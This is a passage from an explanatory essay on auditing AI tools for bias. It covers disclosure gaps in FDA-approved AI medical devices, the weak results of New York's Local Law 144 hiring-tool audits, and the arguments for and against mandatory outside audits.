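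Hospitals that rely on a manufacturer's testing often get little information from it. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the approvals reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their ages. 9% included a study to follow the device's performance after approval.

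Reporting who took part in a test also requires much less than reporting how well the device worked for each group. Some manufacturers may have done that analysis and kept it private, so these figures measure disclosure rather than testing. Either way, a hospital choosing between two devices doesn't have the results for each group.

### Do legal duties change behaviour?

Local Law 144 led to the publication of some audits that would not otherwise have been public. It also led some employers to stop using hiring tools, as Columbia News Service reported. Whether applicants gained from that depends on what replaced the tools. Recruiters can be biased too, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

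There is much less evidence that the law made any tool fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found a matching 2024 report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year that an employer uses a tool. Even the matched reports were hard to compare, because some of the later ones seemed to reuse data from the same period, and readers often couldn't tell whether the supplier had changed the tool.

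Employers' incentives may explain the weak response. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants useful evidence for a discrimination claim, while one that publishes nothing risks a fine from a department that had found one possible violation among 32 companies. A cautious lawyer could easily advise against publishing, especially where it is arguable whether the law applies.

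Companies have responded more clearly to other kinds of pressure. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ improved their products after *Gender Shades* published comparable results for each company by name, and Meta changed its housing adverts under a settlement with monitored targets. Local Law 144 provides neither comparable results nor a target. These cases suggest that a duty to publish needs comparable results or a target to change what companies do, though two cases can't establish a general rule and both concern famous companies with reputations to protect.

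### Should outside audits be mandatory?

The first argument for mandatory audits is that suppliers have a conflict of interest. A supplier that finds a gap has to choose between an expensive correction and an awkward disclosure, and customers rarely have the data or skill to check. Outsiders discovered many of the best-documented gaps, including those in face analysis and in the British police database. A legal duty would also keep careful companies from losing business to rivals that test nothing. The hospital survey also supports mandatory audits, because the hospitals least able to check a model themselves would gain most from an outside check.

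Critics reply that an audit can confirm that the paperwork is complete without showing that the tool is fair. The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that marked tools as having "passed" various standards even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed anything. Another report, based entirely on test data, showed every result in green. An auditor with a choice of datasets can also publish the one with the best ratios. When the law took effect, some news outlets told readers that companies would now have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias, and readers who believed this would have been better off with no audit.

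The New York evidence supports the critics of this law, but much of the failure comes from the law's details. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers file audits in a central public register, in a standard format, with the tool's version number and the period the data cover. Employers would have to keep old audits available, whereas some now replace last year's report with this year's. Auditors would also cover more groups. These changes would make evasion easier to spot and let outsiders compare tools. A regulator would still need to check employers that file nothing and limit their freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

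Even with better filing, hiring audits would still report selection rates rather than error rates, so an auditor can do little more than ask the employer to justify the differences. In medicine and face recognition, testers can often establish the right answer, so a law could require false positive and false negative rates for each group. A regulator could also have suppliers pay for one outside test on records from many hospitals, which would include enough patients from small groups to detect a modest gap in error rates. Each hospital would still need to check the model on its own patients.
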